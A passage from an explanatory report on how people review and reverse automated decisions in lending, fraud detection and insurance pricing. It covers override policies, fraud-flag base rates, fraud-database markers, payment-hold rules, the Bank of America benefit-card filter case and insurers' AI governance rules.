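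When a team finds a disparity, it usually looks for a fairer model that predicts about as well. Most interviewees described removing one input at a time. A few lenders built thousands of versions and accepted a 1–2% loss of performance, but others accepted no loss. Business executives generally made the final choice, with the fair lending team advising them.

Regulators' examinations motivated this work more than lawsuits did. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review." Lenders may therefore be doing less now that the CFPB has stopped looking for disparate impact. The interviews predate the rule change and did not include smaller lenders or state regulators.

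Many lenders also kept demographic data, and sometimes the test results, away from the people who built the models. One engineer described modellers who had to change a model without knowing what was wrong with it. To avoid the same problem with overrides, a bank could show its analysts pairs of similar files that ended differently, without revealing each applicant's demographic group. The analysts could then see, for example, that they had phoned one applicant's employer but not the other's.

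Lenders usually don't know an applicant's race, except for mortgages, where applicants may disclose it. For other loans, many lenders estimate it from surnames and addresses. With only 24 low-side approvals in group B, a few wrong guesses could change the result noticeably, so the bank should combine several months of data.

### Should overrides be rare?

The simplest way to reduce uneven treatment is to allow very few overrides. A score gives the same weight to the same facts, whoever the applicant is. A bank that makes hundreds of exceptions has to be able to explain, for each one, why someone else didn't get one.

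But strict uniformity also preserves the model's errors. Suppose 60 applicants a month are on parental leave and score below the cut-off, and 40 of them would repay. If the bank allows no overrides, it treats those 40 alike and wrongly declines them all. If analysts use their own judgment and approve 25 of the 40, those applicants are better off, but the other 15 may be treated worse than the 25 for no good reason.

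A written rule that accepts a confirmed return to work from any applicant could help most of the 40 and would be easier to defend. It also fits the evidence that loan officers improve on a model mainly when they have facts the model lacks. A tight policy should therefore limit reversals based on hunches much more than those based on verified facts.

To correct an imbalance, the bank has to change the uneven practice behind it, for example by having analysts ask every applicant with a recent drop in income for the same evidence. It can't tell analysts to approve more people from one group, because that would itself be disparate treatment. The April rule also bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes.

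### A one-page override policy

This policy would suit the bank in the example. Another lender would need its own limits and a check against local law.

| Permitted reason | Evidence | Approval level | Notice | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed future income | Employer's letter checked by phone, or signed contracts if self-employed | Analyst for a shortfall of up to 20 points; credit manager above that | Approval letter that replaces any decline | Decide within 5 working days of receiving the evidence; send the letter the next working day |
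| Income or savings missing from the form | Bank statements or other documents | Same as for future income | Same as for future income | Same as for future income |
| Judgment alone, for a shortfall of up to 3 points | Written note of the facts that outweigh the score | Analyst and second reviewer | Same as for future income | Decide within 5 working days of the request |
| Damaging new fact before the customer accepts an offer | Document or call record that confirms the fact | Analyst and second reviewer | Phone call if an offer is open, then an adverse action notice with the actual reasons | Call the same day; send the notice by day 30 after the application is complete |
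| Failed contract condition after acceptance | The contract term and proof that the condition failed | Credit manager and legal team | Phone call, then an adverse action notice with the actual reasons | Decide before payment; send the notice by day 30 after the application is complete |

These rules apply to every case:

- A second reviewer must approve any low-side override on a loan above $5,000.
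- Analysts ask for the same evidence, and allow the same extra time, whenever files have the same gap.
- Customers approved below the cut-off pay the rate for the lowest passing scores.
- Nobody decides an application from a relative, friend or business contact.
- If the data is wrong, staff correct it and rescore the application before anyone considers an override.
- If an application has no decision by day 25, a supervisor takes it over so that the notice goes out by day 30.
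- The fair lending team checks low-side and high-side overrides separately every quarter, and can suspend a permitted reason if analysts are applying it unevenly.

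## Reversing a fraud flag

Most payments that a bank's software flags as possible fraud are genuine. Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 0.1% are fraudulent, and its software catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of the genuine payments. It would flag 800 of the 1,000 frauds and 4,995 of the 999,000 genuine payments, so about 86% of its 5,795 flags would be wrong.

Most fraud flags are wrong because genuine payments far outnumber frauds. Catching every fraud would hardly help, since 83% of flags would still be wrong. Halving the false-positive rate to 0.25% instead would help more, but 76% would still be wrong.

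If an analyst needs 10 minutes to check each flag, the whole queue takes 966 hours, or roughly a month's work for seven analysts. They would spend about 830 of those hours checking flags on honest customers.

### What the queue does to analysts

An analyst reviewing these flags sees about six genuine payments for every fraud. She would be right 86% of the time if she released every payment without looking, so her accuracy is a poor measure of how well she works. Fatigue may gradually lead a loan analyst to agree with the software, but it may also lead a fraud analyst to release everything.

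Accuracy also varies widely between flags, which the average doesn't show. Suppose the 500 flags with the highest scores include 400 of the frauds. Then 80% of those flags are right, compared with fewer than 8% of the other 5,295. An analyst who expects every flag to be a false alarm will wrongly reverse many in the first group, so her screen should show how often similar flags have turned out to be fraud.

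Analysts still make mistakes when they review carefully. If they recognise 95% of the genuine payments and 75% of the frauds, they release 200 frauds and keep blocking the other 600, along with about 250 genuine payments. Nearly three in ten of the payments they confirm as fraud are therefore genuine. The customers who made those genuine payments need a way to appeal, preferably to a different analyst.

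There is little direct evidence on how well fraud analysts work with AI that ranks their cases. Ugale (2026) argues in *Bias in the Loop* that examiners at US government agencies may rely too much on AI risk scores or look mainly for familiar kinds of fraud. Ugale reasons from how people tend to behave under pressure and does not measure the examiners' decisions.

*Designing fraud-prevention systems that keep analysts in the loop* (2026) recommends that analysts also check samples of the payments that software automatically approved or blocked. This should work well for blocks, where mistakes are common, but it works poorly for approvals, because the 200 missed frauds in the example are spread among 994,205 payments. An analyst would have to check about 5,000 randomly chosen approvals to find one missed fraud. Analysts would do better to sample the approvals that scored just below the threshold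 for a flag, and to learn about other missed frauds from customers who report a theft.

### What a flag can trigger

*Designing fraud-prevention systems that keep analysts in the loop* also recommends keeping a model's score separate from the policy that turns it into an action. A reviewer can then choose a milder action without having to dispute the score, for example by holding one payment instead of freezing the whole account. The time she has to correct a mistake depends on the action, roughly as follows:

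| Action | Time before a mistake does serious harm | What a reversal involves |
|---|---|---|
| Extra verification | Minutes, before the customer gives up on the purchase | Accept her proof and let the payment continue |
| Delayed payment | Hours, or until the bill is due | Release the original payment |
| Blocked card | Minutes if she is at a till or a petrol station | Unblock the card and ask her to pay again |
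| Frozen account | Hours if her wages or rent are due | Restore access and deal with every payment that failed in the meantime |
| Closed account | Until the closing date, which may be the same day | Cancel the closure, or open a new account and redirect her wages and bills |
| Denied insurance claim | Days or weeks, depending on whether she can pay for the repair or treatment herself | Reopen the claim, pay it and cover the costs of the delay |

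### Holding a payment or letting it go

If a bank releases a fraudulent payment by mistake, it may not get the money back. EUbusiness' *Settlement in Seconds, Risk in Real Time* (2026) points out that an instant payment that arrives on a Sunday can't be recalled on Monday. In Brazil, as mentioned earlier, the official process recovered only 9% of the value in accepted fraud claims. A bank can always release a legitimate payment it held by mistake, but by then the customer may have missed a rent payment.

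Let q be the chance that a flagged payment is fraudulent, A the amount, s the share that the bank could recover later, and H the harm from holding a genuine payment. Holding does less damage than releasing if:

q·(1 − s)·A > (1 − q)·H

With 9% recovery, a fraudulent $2,000 payment would cost $1,820. If a one-hour delay costs an honest customer $20, the bank should hold the payment whenever the chance of fraud is above about 1.1%. If the delay makes her miss the rent and costs her $300, the chance must be above 14.2%. The average flag in the earlier example has a 13.8% chance of being right. The bank should therefore hold an average flagged payment for an hour, but release it before the rent deadline unless it finds more evidence of fraud.

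A queue sorted only by score does not account for these deadlines. The bank could also move a case up when a payment looks like rent or the account is about to receive wages. It could let customers mark a payment as urgent too. That mark justifies an earlier review, but it is weak grounds for releasing the payment because scammers often tell their victims to hurry.

An analyst who can't settle a case in time may be able to release part of the money. If a customer has $3,000 in a frozen account, letting her withdraw $400 for food and transport limits the possible loss to $400 while the review continues.

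### Clearing a false flag

On a Friday morning, a man sends his first rent payment of $1,800 to a new landlord from a new phone. The bank's software holds the payment, marks him as a high-risk customer and records a warning against the phone. His wife uses the same phone for her own account, so the software marks her as well. At 11:00 an analyst calls him on a number the bank already had, checks the tenancy agreement and decides that the payment is genuine. The reversal follows the general procedure described earlier, but it must also clear the markings on both customers and the warning against the phone, which would otherwise remain after the bank releases the payment.

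The analyst should release the original payment, because asking the customer for a second one could pay the landlord twice. If the bank has already refused the payment, the customer has to send it again, and the analyst needs to make sure the software doesn't stop the new payment too.

The customer's risk status also has to change. A fraud model may count a customer's earlier flags, so a false flag can make another more likely. The bank should mark the flag as false so that the model doesn't count it, and then recalculate the customer's risk status.

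The same applies to his wife's account and the phone. The software should remove any warning based only on his flag, but keep any warning that has separate evidence, such as someone using the phone with a stolen card.

The release also affects how the bank trains its model. *Designing fraud-prevention systems that keep analysts in the loop* warns that undetected frauds stay in the training data as genuine payments. A victim who trusts a scammer will often confirm a payment when the bank calls, so "customer confirmed by phone" is weaker evidence that the payment is genuine than "analyst verified the landlord". The decision record should distinguish between the two.

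### Shared fraud databases

A fraud flag does more damage if the bank shares it with other firms. In the UK, members of the fraud prevention organisation Cifas record cases in its National Fraud Database, where other members can see them. They recorded more than 444,000 cases in 2025, the most in any year, according to Gherson's *What is Fraudscape 2026, what does it tell us about increasing fraud* (2026).

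To file a fraud entry known as a Cifas marker, a firm needs evidence strong enough that it could confidently report the customer to the police. The ombudsman quotes this standard in *DRN-6276164*, a decision from the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between UK customers and financial firms. A software flag alone is not enough. A firm also shouldn't file a marker against someone who acted unwittingly, such as a customer who let a friend use her account without knowing why.

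People may discover a marker only when another firm acts on it. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5919264*, a man had trouble arranging insurance and then learned that HSBC had filed a marker against him. In another of the Service's decisions, *DRN-6096637*, a car dealer called Mr K found out about his marker after his bank said it would close his account. Volkswagen Financial Services had received a car finance application in his name with altered bank statements. Mr K said that a fraudster had probably reused documents from his business loan applications.

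The ombudsman rejected his complaint. The lender had confirmed the alterations with the bank that issued the statements, and had compared a video selfie with the photo on his driving licence. But according to the decision, if Mr K could prove that someone else had applied, he probably couldn't complain to the ombudsman, because he would never have been the lender's customer. He would have to rely on the lender, Cifas or a court.

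Cifas will review a disputed marker only after the customer has asked Cifas for her data, complained to the firm that filed the marker and received the firm's final response, according to Cifas' *Complaints Form*. Some firms correct mistakes sooner. After a complaint, the car lender Moneybarn accepted that it shouldn't have filed a marker and agreed to remove it immediately, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6056923*.

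Removing the fraud marker doesn't reopen an account that another bank closed because of it. The firm that filed the marker may not know who has acted on it, so the firm should at least give the customer a letter saying the marker was wrong, which she can show to her bank and insurer.

The ombudsman received more than 1,380 complaints about closed current accounts in 2022/23 and upheld a quarter of them, according to *Banks accused of closing accounts of innocent customers*. It also upheld more than half of the complaints about markers filed by TSB in 2018/19 and 2019/20. These figures cover only customers who complained, so they don't show how many markers are wrong overall.

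### When the same rule flags him next month

The man's rent is due again in four weeks. The bank can release each payment as it comes, give him a temporary exemption or change the rule for everyone. *Designing fraud-prevention systems that keep analysts in the loop* cites research showing that criminals change their methods once they know how a bank detects fraud, so each option needs some protection against people who would exploit it.

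| Remedy | What it covers | How a fraudster could exploit it | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off release | This payment | Coach the victim to confirm it when the bank calls | Ask open questions and check the payee independently |
| Time-limited exemption | Similar payments by this customer until a set date | Take over the account, or make a harmless payment first to earn the exemption | Limit it to one payee, one device and a maximum amount |
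| Rule change | Payments by all customers | Send small test payments to find the gap, then use it repeatedly | Test the change on past payments and watch for new losses |

A one-off release is safest for the bank, but the man would have to answer the same questions every month. A narrow exemption would suit him better. The bank could let him pay up to $1,800 a month to this landlord from this phone until the lease ends. Someone who took over his account could use the exemption only to pay his rent. If the bank instead exempted all his payments for 30 days, a thief could empty the account.

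The exemption could also start after a short delay. Under the EU's planned Payment Services Regulation, a spending limit increase that a customer requests remotely takes effect after four hours by default, according to Finologee, a company that sells software to banks. The delay gives the real account holder time to notice a request she didn't make.

A rule change is better when many customers have the same problem. Suppose the rule flags 500 payments a month, including 20 frauds. An exception for landlords the bank has verified would remove 150 flags, one of them on a $1,500 fraud. The bank would save $1,000 in analysts' time (25 hours at $40 an hour), so it would lose $500 overall. But 149 honest customers would avoid a hold, which makes the exception worthwhile if a hold costs each of them more than about $3.40. If criminals find the gap and five such frauds get through each month, the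 exception would be worthwhile only if a hold costs each customer more than $40.

### How long a bank can hold a payment

In the UK, a bank can delay a suspicious outgoing payment until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) sets out the conditions. If the order arrives on a Monday, the bank must establish reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by the end of Tuesday, and by then must also tell the customer about the delay, the reason and anything they need to do. It then has until the end of Friday to investigate, but must release the payment as soon as it knows the payment should go ahead. The rule covers sterling payments within the UK, and excludes card payments that the shop initiates.

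The FCA wants an objective factual basis, beyond speculation, for suspecting fraud, but doesn't say how likely fraud has to be. It also says that an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious. A flag that is wrong six times out of seven seems to justify contacting the customer, but not a four-day delay.

UK banks also have a financial incentive to hold too many payments. Foot Anstey's *Payment Delays* describes how, since 7 October 2024, they have had to reimburse customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money through Faster Payments or CHAPS, two of the main transfer systems. The limit is £85,000 per case, according to Binar. If a bank delays a genuine payment, it owes the customer only the interest and charges that result directly, such as a late fee. The FCA excludes wider losses, such as a missed investment. A bank could therefore lose thousands of pounds by releasing a scam payment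 but only £30 by delaying a genuine rent payment.

The FCA expects banks to record the grounds for each delay, its length and whether they eventually made the payment. A bank can use these records to see how many honest customers had payments delayed.

According to Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, adopted its position on the new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October 2026, and Parliament still had to vote. Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, probably in late 2028 at the earliest.

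According to Finologee, the agreed text has two thresholds for returning incoming payments. The recipient's bank may return a payment if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud, and must return it if the evidence is "clear and incontrovertible", so a reviewer has discretion only in the first case. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* leaves out this distinction and says that the bank "will have to freeze any transaction it finds suspicious".

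For instant payments, the recipient's bank has 10 seconds to report that it is sending the money back, so software will have to make that decision. If a reviewer later finds that the payment was genuine, she can't release it, because the money has already gone back to the sender. The sender has to make a new payment, and the recipient's bank has to make sure that the rule that flagged the first one doesn't return it too.

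The text would also make a bank refund customers who were deceived by someone posing as that bank, within 15 business days after they reported the fraud to the bank and the police. The bank could refuse only if it had good reason to suspect the customer of fraud or gross negligence, and it would have to ask the customer what happened before concluding that there was gross negligence. Banks would have to share fraud data with each other, but couldn't draw adverse conclusions about a customer from shared data alone. Until the regulation applies, the GDPR can still give a customer the right to have a person review an automated freeze, even though the AI Act's high-risk list leaves out fraud detection.

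In the US, the main deadlines apply when a customer reports an electronic transfer she didn't authorise. The bank has 10 business days to investigate, according to the CFPB. It can take 45 calendar days if it credits her account with the disputed amount in the meantime, and 90 days in some cases, such as debit card purchases in shops. These rules generally don't protect a customer who was tricked into sending the money herself.

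### What a bank can't tell the customer

Banks must report suspected money laundering and some other crimes to the authorities. US law prohibits a bank from telling anyone involved in a transaction that it has reported the transaction, and the UK and the EU have similar bans on "tipping off" a suspect. The FCA therefore says that a UK bank, which must normally explain a delay, shouldn't notify the customer if doing so would be unlawful or if its enquiries lead it to suspect that she took part in the fraud.

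This makes an appeal harder, because the customer can't respond to evidence she hasn't seen. The reviewer can still ask her for the contract behind a payment or the source of a deposit, as in any other review. The bank should use the same wording for every customer. If staff say "we can't discuss this" only when the bank has filed a report, the phrase reveals that a report exists. It is safer to let call centre staff see which documents to request but not whether the bank has filed a report.

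Under the ban, a bank can generally still tell a customer that it has frozen her account, how she can prove her identity and where she can complain. The bank can also lift the flag after filing a report. But the analyst should get approval from the officer responsible for these reports before releasing the money, because a bank that knowingly handles criminal funds may commit an offence. If the suspicion turns out to be wrong, that officer can send the authorities the new evidence.

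### Bank of America's fraud filter

The Bank of America case described earlier shows what can happen when customers have no quick way to challenge a flag. A filter treated people who reported thefts from their benefit cards as suspects, and the CFPB found that the bank had used it to wrongly refuse about 188,000 claims without further investigation.

Until March 2021 the bank froze the accounts behind these claims, which also blocked new benefits. Its refusal letters to Californians didn't mention the freeze. From December 2020 it sent a separate letter several days after freezing an account, but some people never received one. Cardholders had to report thefts by phone, and from September to December 2020 they waited more than an hour on average to reach the team that took their claims.

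Californians could generally avoid the overloaded state agency only if their complaint reached the bank's executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media. On 18 March 2021 the bank replaced the freezes with blocks, which a customer could lift by proving her identity to the bank itself. The blocks made mistakes easier to reverse but not less common, because the bank kept the same filter for almost three more months.

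In June 2021 a federal court ordered the bank not to consider the filter's results when investigating the Californians' claims (*Yick v. Bank of America*, 2021). The CFPB's less strict 2022 order bans refusals and freezes based solely on an automated filter and requires the bank to consider all relevant information. The court's order prevents a flag from influencing the investigator, but it also excludes any useful evidence in the flag. This restriction seems reasonable for a filter with such a poor record, but probably too strict for one that is usually right.

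The bank was also slow to correct its mistakes. It had taken back money already paid on claims, and until at least December 2021 it returned that money only to people who asked. Once a bank knows a rule was wrong, it should use its records to find everyone the rule affected.

The CFPB fined Bank of America $100 million, and the OCC fined it $125 million. CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* estimated that the bank would also pay customers hundreds of millions of dollars. The bank had to repay the stolen money, add a lump sum for the time customers had no access to their accounts, and offer an individual review to anyone who had lost more than that.

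In June 2025 a federal judge allowed the California case to proceed as a class action, and one of the lawyers bringing it put the number of cardholders at 109,000, according to Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy's *Federal Court Certifies Five California Classes in Pandemic Unemployment Benefits Case* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *BofA Stuck With Suit Over Nevada Prepaid Benefits-Card Program* (2026) reports that another judge let most claims in a similar Nevada case go ahead in January 2026, more than five years after the first freezes.

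## Reversing an insurance price

A bank can usually lend to someone its software declined if an analyst with enough authority approves the loan. An insurer often has less freedom to change a price. In most US states, a car or home insurer must charge every customer the premium produced by the rating rules it has filed with the state. Even where it can start using new rates without approval, the state may object to them later.

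An employee who takes $100 off a premium because a customer has had a hard year may therefore be breaking the law. The agent who sold the policy generally can't give the customer that $100 out of her commission either, because most states restrict rebates.

But the same law requires the insurer to charge the right price, so a reviewer can and should correct a premium if the software misapplied the filed rules.

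### What a reviewer can lawfully change

| Problem | What the reviewer can do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong information, such as another driver's crash on the customer's record | Correct it and recalculate the premium | The new premium must follow the filed rules |
| Wrong rating tier | Move the customer to the tier whose criteria she meets | She can use judgment only where the criteria allow it |
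| Credit record damaged by illness, divorce or a similar event | Make an exception to the credit-based part of the price | State law limits which events count |
| A business that is safer than others of its type | Give credits under a filed schedule | Caps on each credit and on the total |
| A correct premium that seems unfair | Report it to the pricing team | The price can change only through a new filing |

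A rating tier is a group of customers whom the insurer expects to cost about the same. The insurer multiplies the premium by the tier's factor, so moving a customer from a factor of 1.25 to 1.00 cuts the premium by 20%. A reviewer can make this move if the software overlooked three years of continuous insurance that the filed criteria reward, but not on the grounds that the customer sounds careful on the phone.

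The exception for credit gives her more room for judgment. Many US insurers use credit-based insurance scores, which predict claims from a person's record of debts and payments. Many states have adopted some version of a model act by the National Council of Insurance Legislators, a group of state lawmakers. The act requires insurers to make reasonable exceptions for extraordinary life circumstances. These include serious illness or injury, the death of a close relative, divorce, identity theft, overseas military deployment and being out of work involuntarily for three months or more.

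The customer normally has to ask in writing, and the insurer can require proof that the event happened and directly affected the customer's credit. Suppose unpaid hospital bills moved a customer into a tier with a factor of 1.30, which raised his premium from $1,000 to $1,300. The reviewer could treat his credit as neutral and restore the $1,000 price. Under the model act, an insurer that makes a reasonable exception doesn't violate its rate filing. A lower income alone would not justify an exception, because these scores don't include income.

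The model act has a separate remedy for wrong credit information. If a credit bureau confirms an error, the insurer has 30 days after learning of it to recalculate the price. The insurer must refund any overpayment for the last 12 months or the policy period, whichever is shorter.

Businesses vary more than households, so insurers often file a schedule rating plan for commercial policies. The plan lists features such as the condition of the premises, safety equipment and staff training, and lets an underwriter add or subtract a percentage for each. A common limit on the total adjustment is 25% in either direction, but limits vary by state and type of insurance.

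Suppose a bakery's premium is $20,000 before any adjustment. Software recommends a 5% credit, which would make the price $19,000. An underwriter reads a recent inspection report and instead gives 8% for a new sprinkler system and 5% for fire training, which lowers the price to $17,400. If a competitor offers the bakery $14,000, she can't match it under a plan that limits credits to 25%, because that would take a 30% credit. She also can't invent reasons for further credits, since the file has to contain evidence for each one.

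### Markets where underwriters can set the price

Britain and most EU countries don't require insurers to file car and home insurance rates. Many US states also exempt some large or unusual commercial risks from rate filing. In these markets an underwriter can replace the software's price with her own, within the limits of her authority and discrimination law. An insurer might let her change a premium by up to 10% on her own and by more with a manager's approval.

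In the UK, the main restriction on home and car insurance prices applies at renewal. Under the FCA's *ICOBS 6B.2 Setting renewal prices*, an insurer can't charge a renewing customer more than the equivalent new business price, which is broadly what the same person would pay as a new customer buying through the same channel. The rule took effect on 1 January 2022 and was meant to stop firms basing prices on how long someone had been a customer, according to the FCA's summary of the remedies.

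This rule makes it much easier for an underwriter to lower a renewal price than to raise it. Suppose the software offers a renewing customer £500, and an underwriter thinks £560 would be right. She can charge £560 only if a new customer with the same details would pay at least that much. If the software would also quote the new customer £500, she has to get the new business price corrected first. She can lower the renewal price to £470 without breaching the rule.

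A combined home and car policy has to pass the test three times, once for each part and once for the package. If the home part costs £300 at renewal and £280 for a new customer, the insurer has to take £20 off it, even if the car part is £40 cheaper at renewal and the whole package costs £800 rather than the new customer's £820.

The insurer applies the test when it prepares the renewal notice. If it later amends the whole offer, it must meet the test again on the day it prepares the revised notice, according to the FCA's *General Insurance Pricing Practices Q&As on the published rules*. Suppose an insurer offers a renewal at £540 on 1 October, when a new customer would also pay £540. On 20 October a reviewer corrects the customer's mileage, which lowers the price to £525 under the old rates. If new business prices have since fallen and a new customer would now pay £515, the revised offer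 can't exceed £515.

The FCA also applies the chapter to home and car policies sold by subscription whenever the insurer raises the price. A reviewer who corrects one of these prices upwards therefore can't assume that the test matters only once a year.

### A correction on day 146

A US driver pays a premium of $1,460 for a year's car insurance. The premium includes a surcharge factor of 1.25 for a crash recorded as her fault. On day 146 she disputes this, saying another driver hit her parked car. The reviewer reads the police report and agrees. Without the surcharge, the premium is $1,168, a difference of $292 a year or 80 cents a day.

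The refund depends on when the correction takes effect:

Corrected from the start: 365 × $0.80 = $292.00

Corrected from day 146: (365 − 146) × $0.80 = $175.20

She should get $292, because the surcharge was wrong from the first day. Refunding her only from the date of the complaint would leave her paying $116.80 for the insurer's mistake. The smaller refund would be right if the facts had changed on day 146, for example if she had moved to a cheaper area. As with the overdraft limit, the reviewer has to choose the effective date.

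Several other records then have to be updated to match the correction. The table assumes a 2% premium tax, a 10% commission and a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers) that takes 30% of each premium and pays 30% of claims.

| Affected item | Correction from the start of the policy |
|---|---|
| Billing | Refund $292 if she paid for the whole year |
| Premium tax | Report $292 less premium, which lowers the tax by $5.84 |
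| Agent's commission | Recover $29.20 if the agent's contract allows it |
| Reinsurance | Report $292 less premium and recover the reinsurer's share of $87.60, before any commission adjustment |
| Renewal | Remove the surcharge and use $1,168 as last year's premium |
| Claims | Check whether the wrong price affected her cover or a payout |

If the insurer refunds the customer but forgets to reverse the tax, commission and reinsurance, it loses $122.64 more than it should. It might prefer to let the agent keep the $29.20 commission, since the agent did nothing wrong.

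A customer who pays monthly is owed a different refund. By day 146 she has paid five instalments of $121.67, and each should have been $97.33. The insurer owes her $121.67 now and should lower the remaining seven instalments to $97.33. If it sent her $292 and also lowered the instalments, it would refund part of the overcharge twice.

Where the customer pays tax on top of the premium, a premium refund should include the tax on the refunded amount. At the UK's standard rate of 12%, that adds £35.04 to a £292 refund.

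The old price can also affect the renewal premium. Some insurers have a filed rule that limits how much a premium can change from one year to the next. If next year's premium should be $1,200 and the rule limits decreases to 10%, an insurer that starts from the wrong premium of $1,460 would charge $1,314. The customer would pay $114 too much because of a surcharge the insurer had already removed.

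An overcharge normally has no effect on a claim, but it can if the insurer cancelled the policy. Suppose the driver had paid $500 when the insurer cancelled her policy for non-payment on day 130, and she crashed on day 140. Her $500 covered only 125 days at the wrong price of $4 a day, but at the correct price of $3.20 it would have covered 156 days, including the day of the crash. The reviewer should send the claim back for a new decision as well as correcting the bill.

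A pricing mistake can also make a payout too low. In the UK, if a customer carelessly gave a wrong answer and should have paid more, the insurer can reduce her claim in proportion. If it believes she should have paid £1,460 instead of £1,168, it may pay only 80% of the claim. If a reviewer later finds that her answer was right and £1,168 was the correct price, the insurer owes her the other 20%, which is £2,000 on a £10,000 claim.

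Undercharges are harder to correct because many US states restrict price increases during a policy, and a customer who answered every question truthfully may reasonably have relied on the quote. Before asking her for more money, the reviewer should check whether the insurer has to wait until renewal.

### When one complaint reveals a wider fault

The reviewer should also ask why the software counted the crash as the driver's fault. If a clerk ticked the wrong box on her file, correcting that file solves the problem. But if the insurer's software treats every crash marked "fault unknown" in the accident records it buys from a vendor as the customer's fault, contrary to the filed rule, every customer with such a record may have paid too much, including people who never noticed.

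Few customers affected by a fault will complain. If the fault affects 1,800 people and one in 50 complains over a year, the insurer gets 36 complaints, or three a month. Each of six reviewers would see about one every two months and might treat it as an isolated mistake. Reviewers are more likely to notice the pattern if they record which rating factor they corrected and where the wrong information came from.

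The insurer should correct the class when other customers with the same inputs would get the same wrong result. It can start by searching for policies with the "fault unknown" code. Suppose it finds 2,400, checks 60 at random and finds that 45 have the wrong surcharge. This suggests that about 1,800 policies are wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1,500 to 2,000. At $292 each, refunds would total about $526,000.

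Checking all 2,400 policies at 20 minutes each would take 800 hours and cost $32,000 at $40 an hour. Refunding everyone without checking would depart from the filed rates unless the regulator agreed to it, because about 600 of these customers probably did cause their crashes.

The complainant shouldn't have to wait for this work. The reviewer can correct her policy at once while the pricing team stops the software from adding more wrong surcharges. The team should then find the other affected policies, including those that have ended, since former customers are owed refunds too.

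The remedy is different when the software follows the filed rules but the rules are poor. Suppose a tier has 10,000 customers who each pay $1,460, and new data show that the expected costs of 2,000 of them justify only $1,168. A reviewer can't lower the price for the first of the 2,000 who complains. The insurer has to file a change, which will usually apply only to new policies and renewals.

That change may also raise other customers' premiums. Lowering 2,000 premiums by $292 each cuts income by $584,000. If the insurer still needs that money to pay the tier's claims, it has to charge the other 8,000 customers $73 more each. An actuary with data on the whole tier can weigh this, but a reviewer handling one complaint can't.

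Human review of a filed price is therefore most useful before the insurer starts using it. Such review is getting harder as AI helps to build the pricing models. Durkin, who heads insurance consulting at the firm LCP, warns in *A human in the loop* that AI can produce an actuarial model in minutes that takes days to review properly. Durkin suggests having AI build reusable components that actuaries test thoroughly once, so that later reviews can focus on how a model uses them and what has changed. This would save time, but a fault in a shared component could affect several products, so the insurer needs to know which prices depend on each component.

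### How supervisors check insurers' AI

US states regulate insurance separately but coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Its 2023 model bulletin, which applies only in states that adopt it, describes how insurers should govern AI, including through a written programme. In 2026 the NAIC worked on a set of questions that examiners can use to check whether insurers follow their own AI governance policies. It renamed the document from "AI Systems Evaluation Tool" to "AI Risk Evaluation Supplement" to avoid confusion about its purpose, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026). The supplement is not a law, a rating or a certification.

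Twelve states, including California, Colorado and Florida, began testing the NAIC's questions about insurers' use of AI in March. The August draft in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) covers AI used for quotes, discounts, rate classification and schedule rating. Where AI directly affects consumers, the insurer has to describe whether a person is involved, how it finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. It also has to explain how it assesses reversibility and tracks complaints about AI. Insurers with good records of corrected policies will find these questions easier to answer.

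The draft also covers generalized linear models, the statistical method behind many ordinary rating factors, so an insurer can't leave out its car pricing model for being old or simple. The NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* change summary says examiners will now explicitly request an inventory of the insurer's models.

However, the draft defines an "adverse consumer outcome" as one that violates insurance standards, which would include a wrong surcharge but not a harsh premium that follows the filed rules. The supplement is therefore better suited to finding misapplied rules than unfair ones.

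The working group planned to revise the draft twice and consider it for adoption at its autumn meeting. The NAIC's *2026 Fall National Meeting* (2026) agenda gives the dates as 14–17 November.

At the group's August meeting, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency for insurers, said a company should be able to show a case where a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. Insurers most often answered questions about governance by saying a human was in the loop, but Imsirovic had seen little documentation. For filed prices, examiners should look for corrected inputs and tiers as well as overrides, because an insurer that never changes a filed premium by hand may just be obeying the law. If it never corrects an input either, it probably isn't looking hard enough for errors.

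Colorado has gone further with binding rules. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) covers insurers that use external consumer data, or algorithms based on it, for individual life insurance, private car insurance and health benefit plans. It doesn't cover home or commercial insurance. Actuarial Review, the magazine of the Casualty Actuarial Society, gives credit scores, shopping patterns and telematics (records of how someone drives) as examples of external data.

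Colorado extended the regulation from life insurers to car and health insurers in October 2025. From 1 July 2026, those insurers had to be ready to show evidence of compliance on request, as InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025) explains. They need documented principles, board-level oversight and a process for handling customers' complaints about the data. These duties mainly concern how insurers govern their systems, and they don't let a reviewer ignore a filed rate. But if telematics data show hard braking on a day when the customer's car was in a garage, the reviewer can correct the data and recalculate the price.

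California may add its own requirements. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reports that the state is surveying insurers about their use of AI and will hold a workshop on 15 December that covers human oversight. Insurers have until 30 December to respond, and the state will use their answers to decide whether it needs more safeguards or guidance.

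The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes life and health insurance pricing but not car or home insurance. In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issued an opinion that clarifies how existing insurance law applies to AI outside the act's prohibited and high-risk categories, according to the European actuaries' association (AAE, 2025). The opinion covers record-keeping, fairness, explainability and human oversight (EIOPA, 2025).

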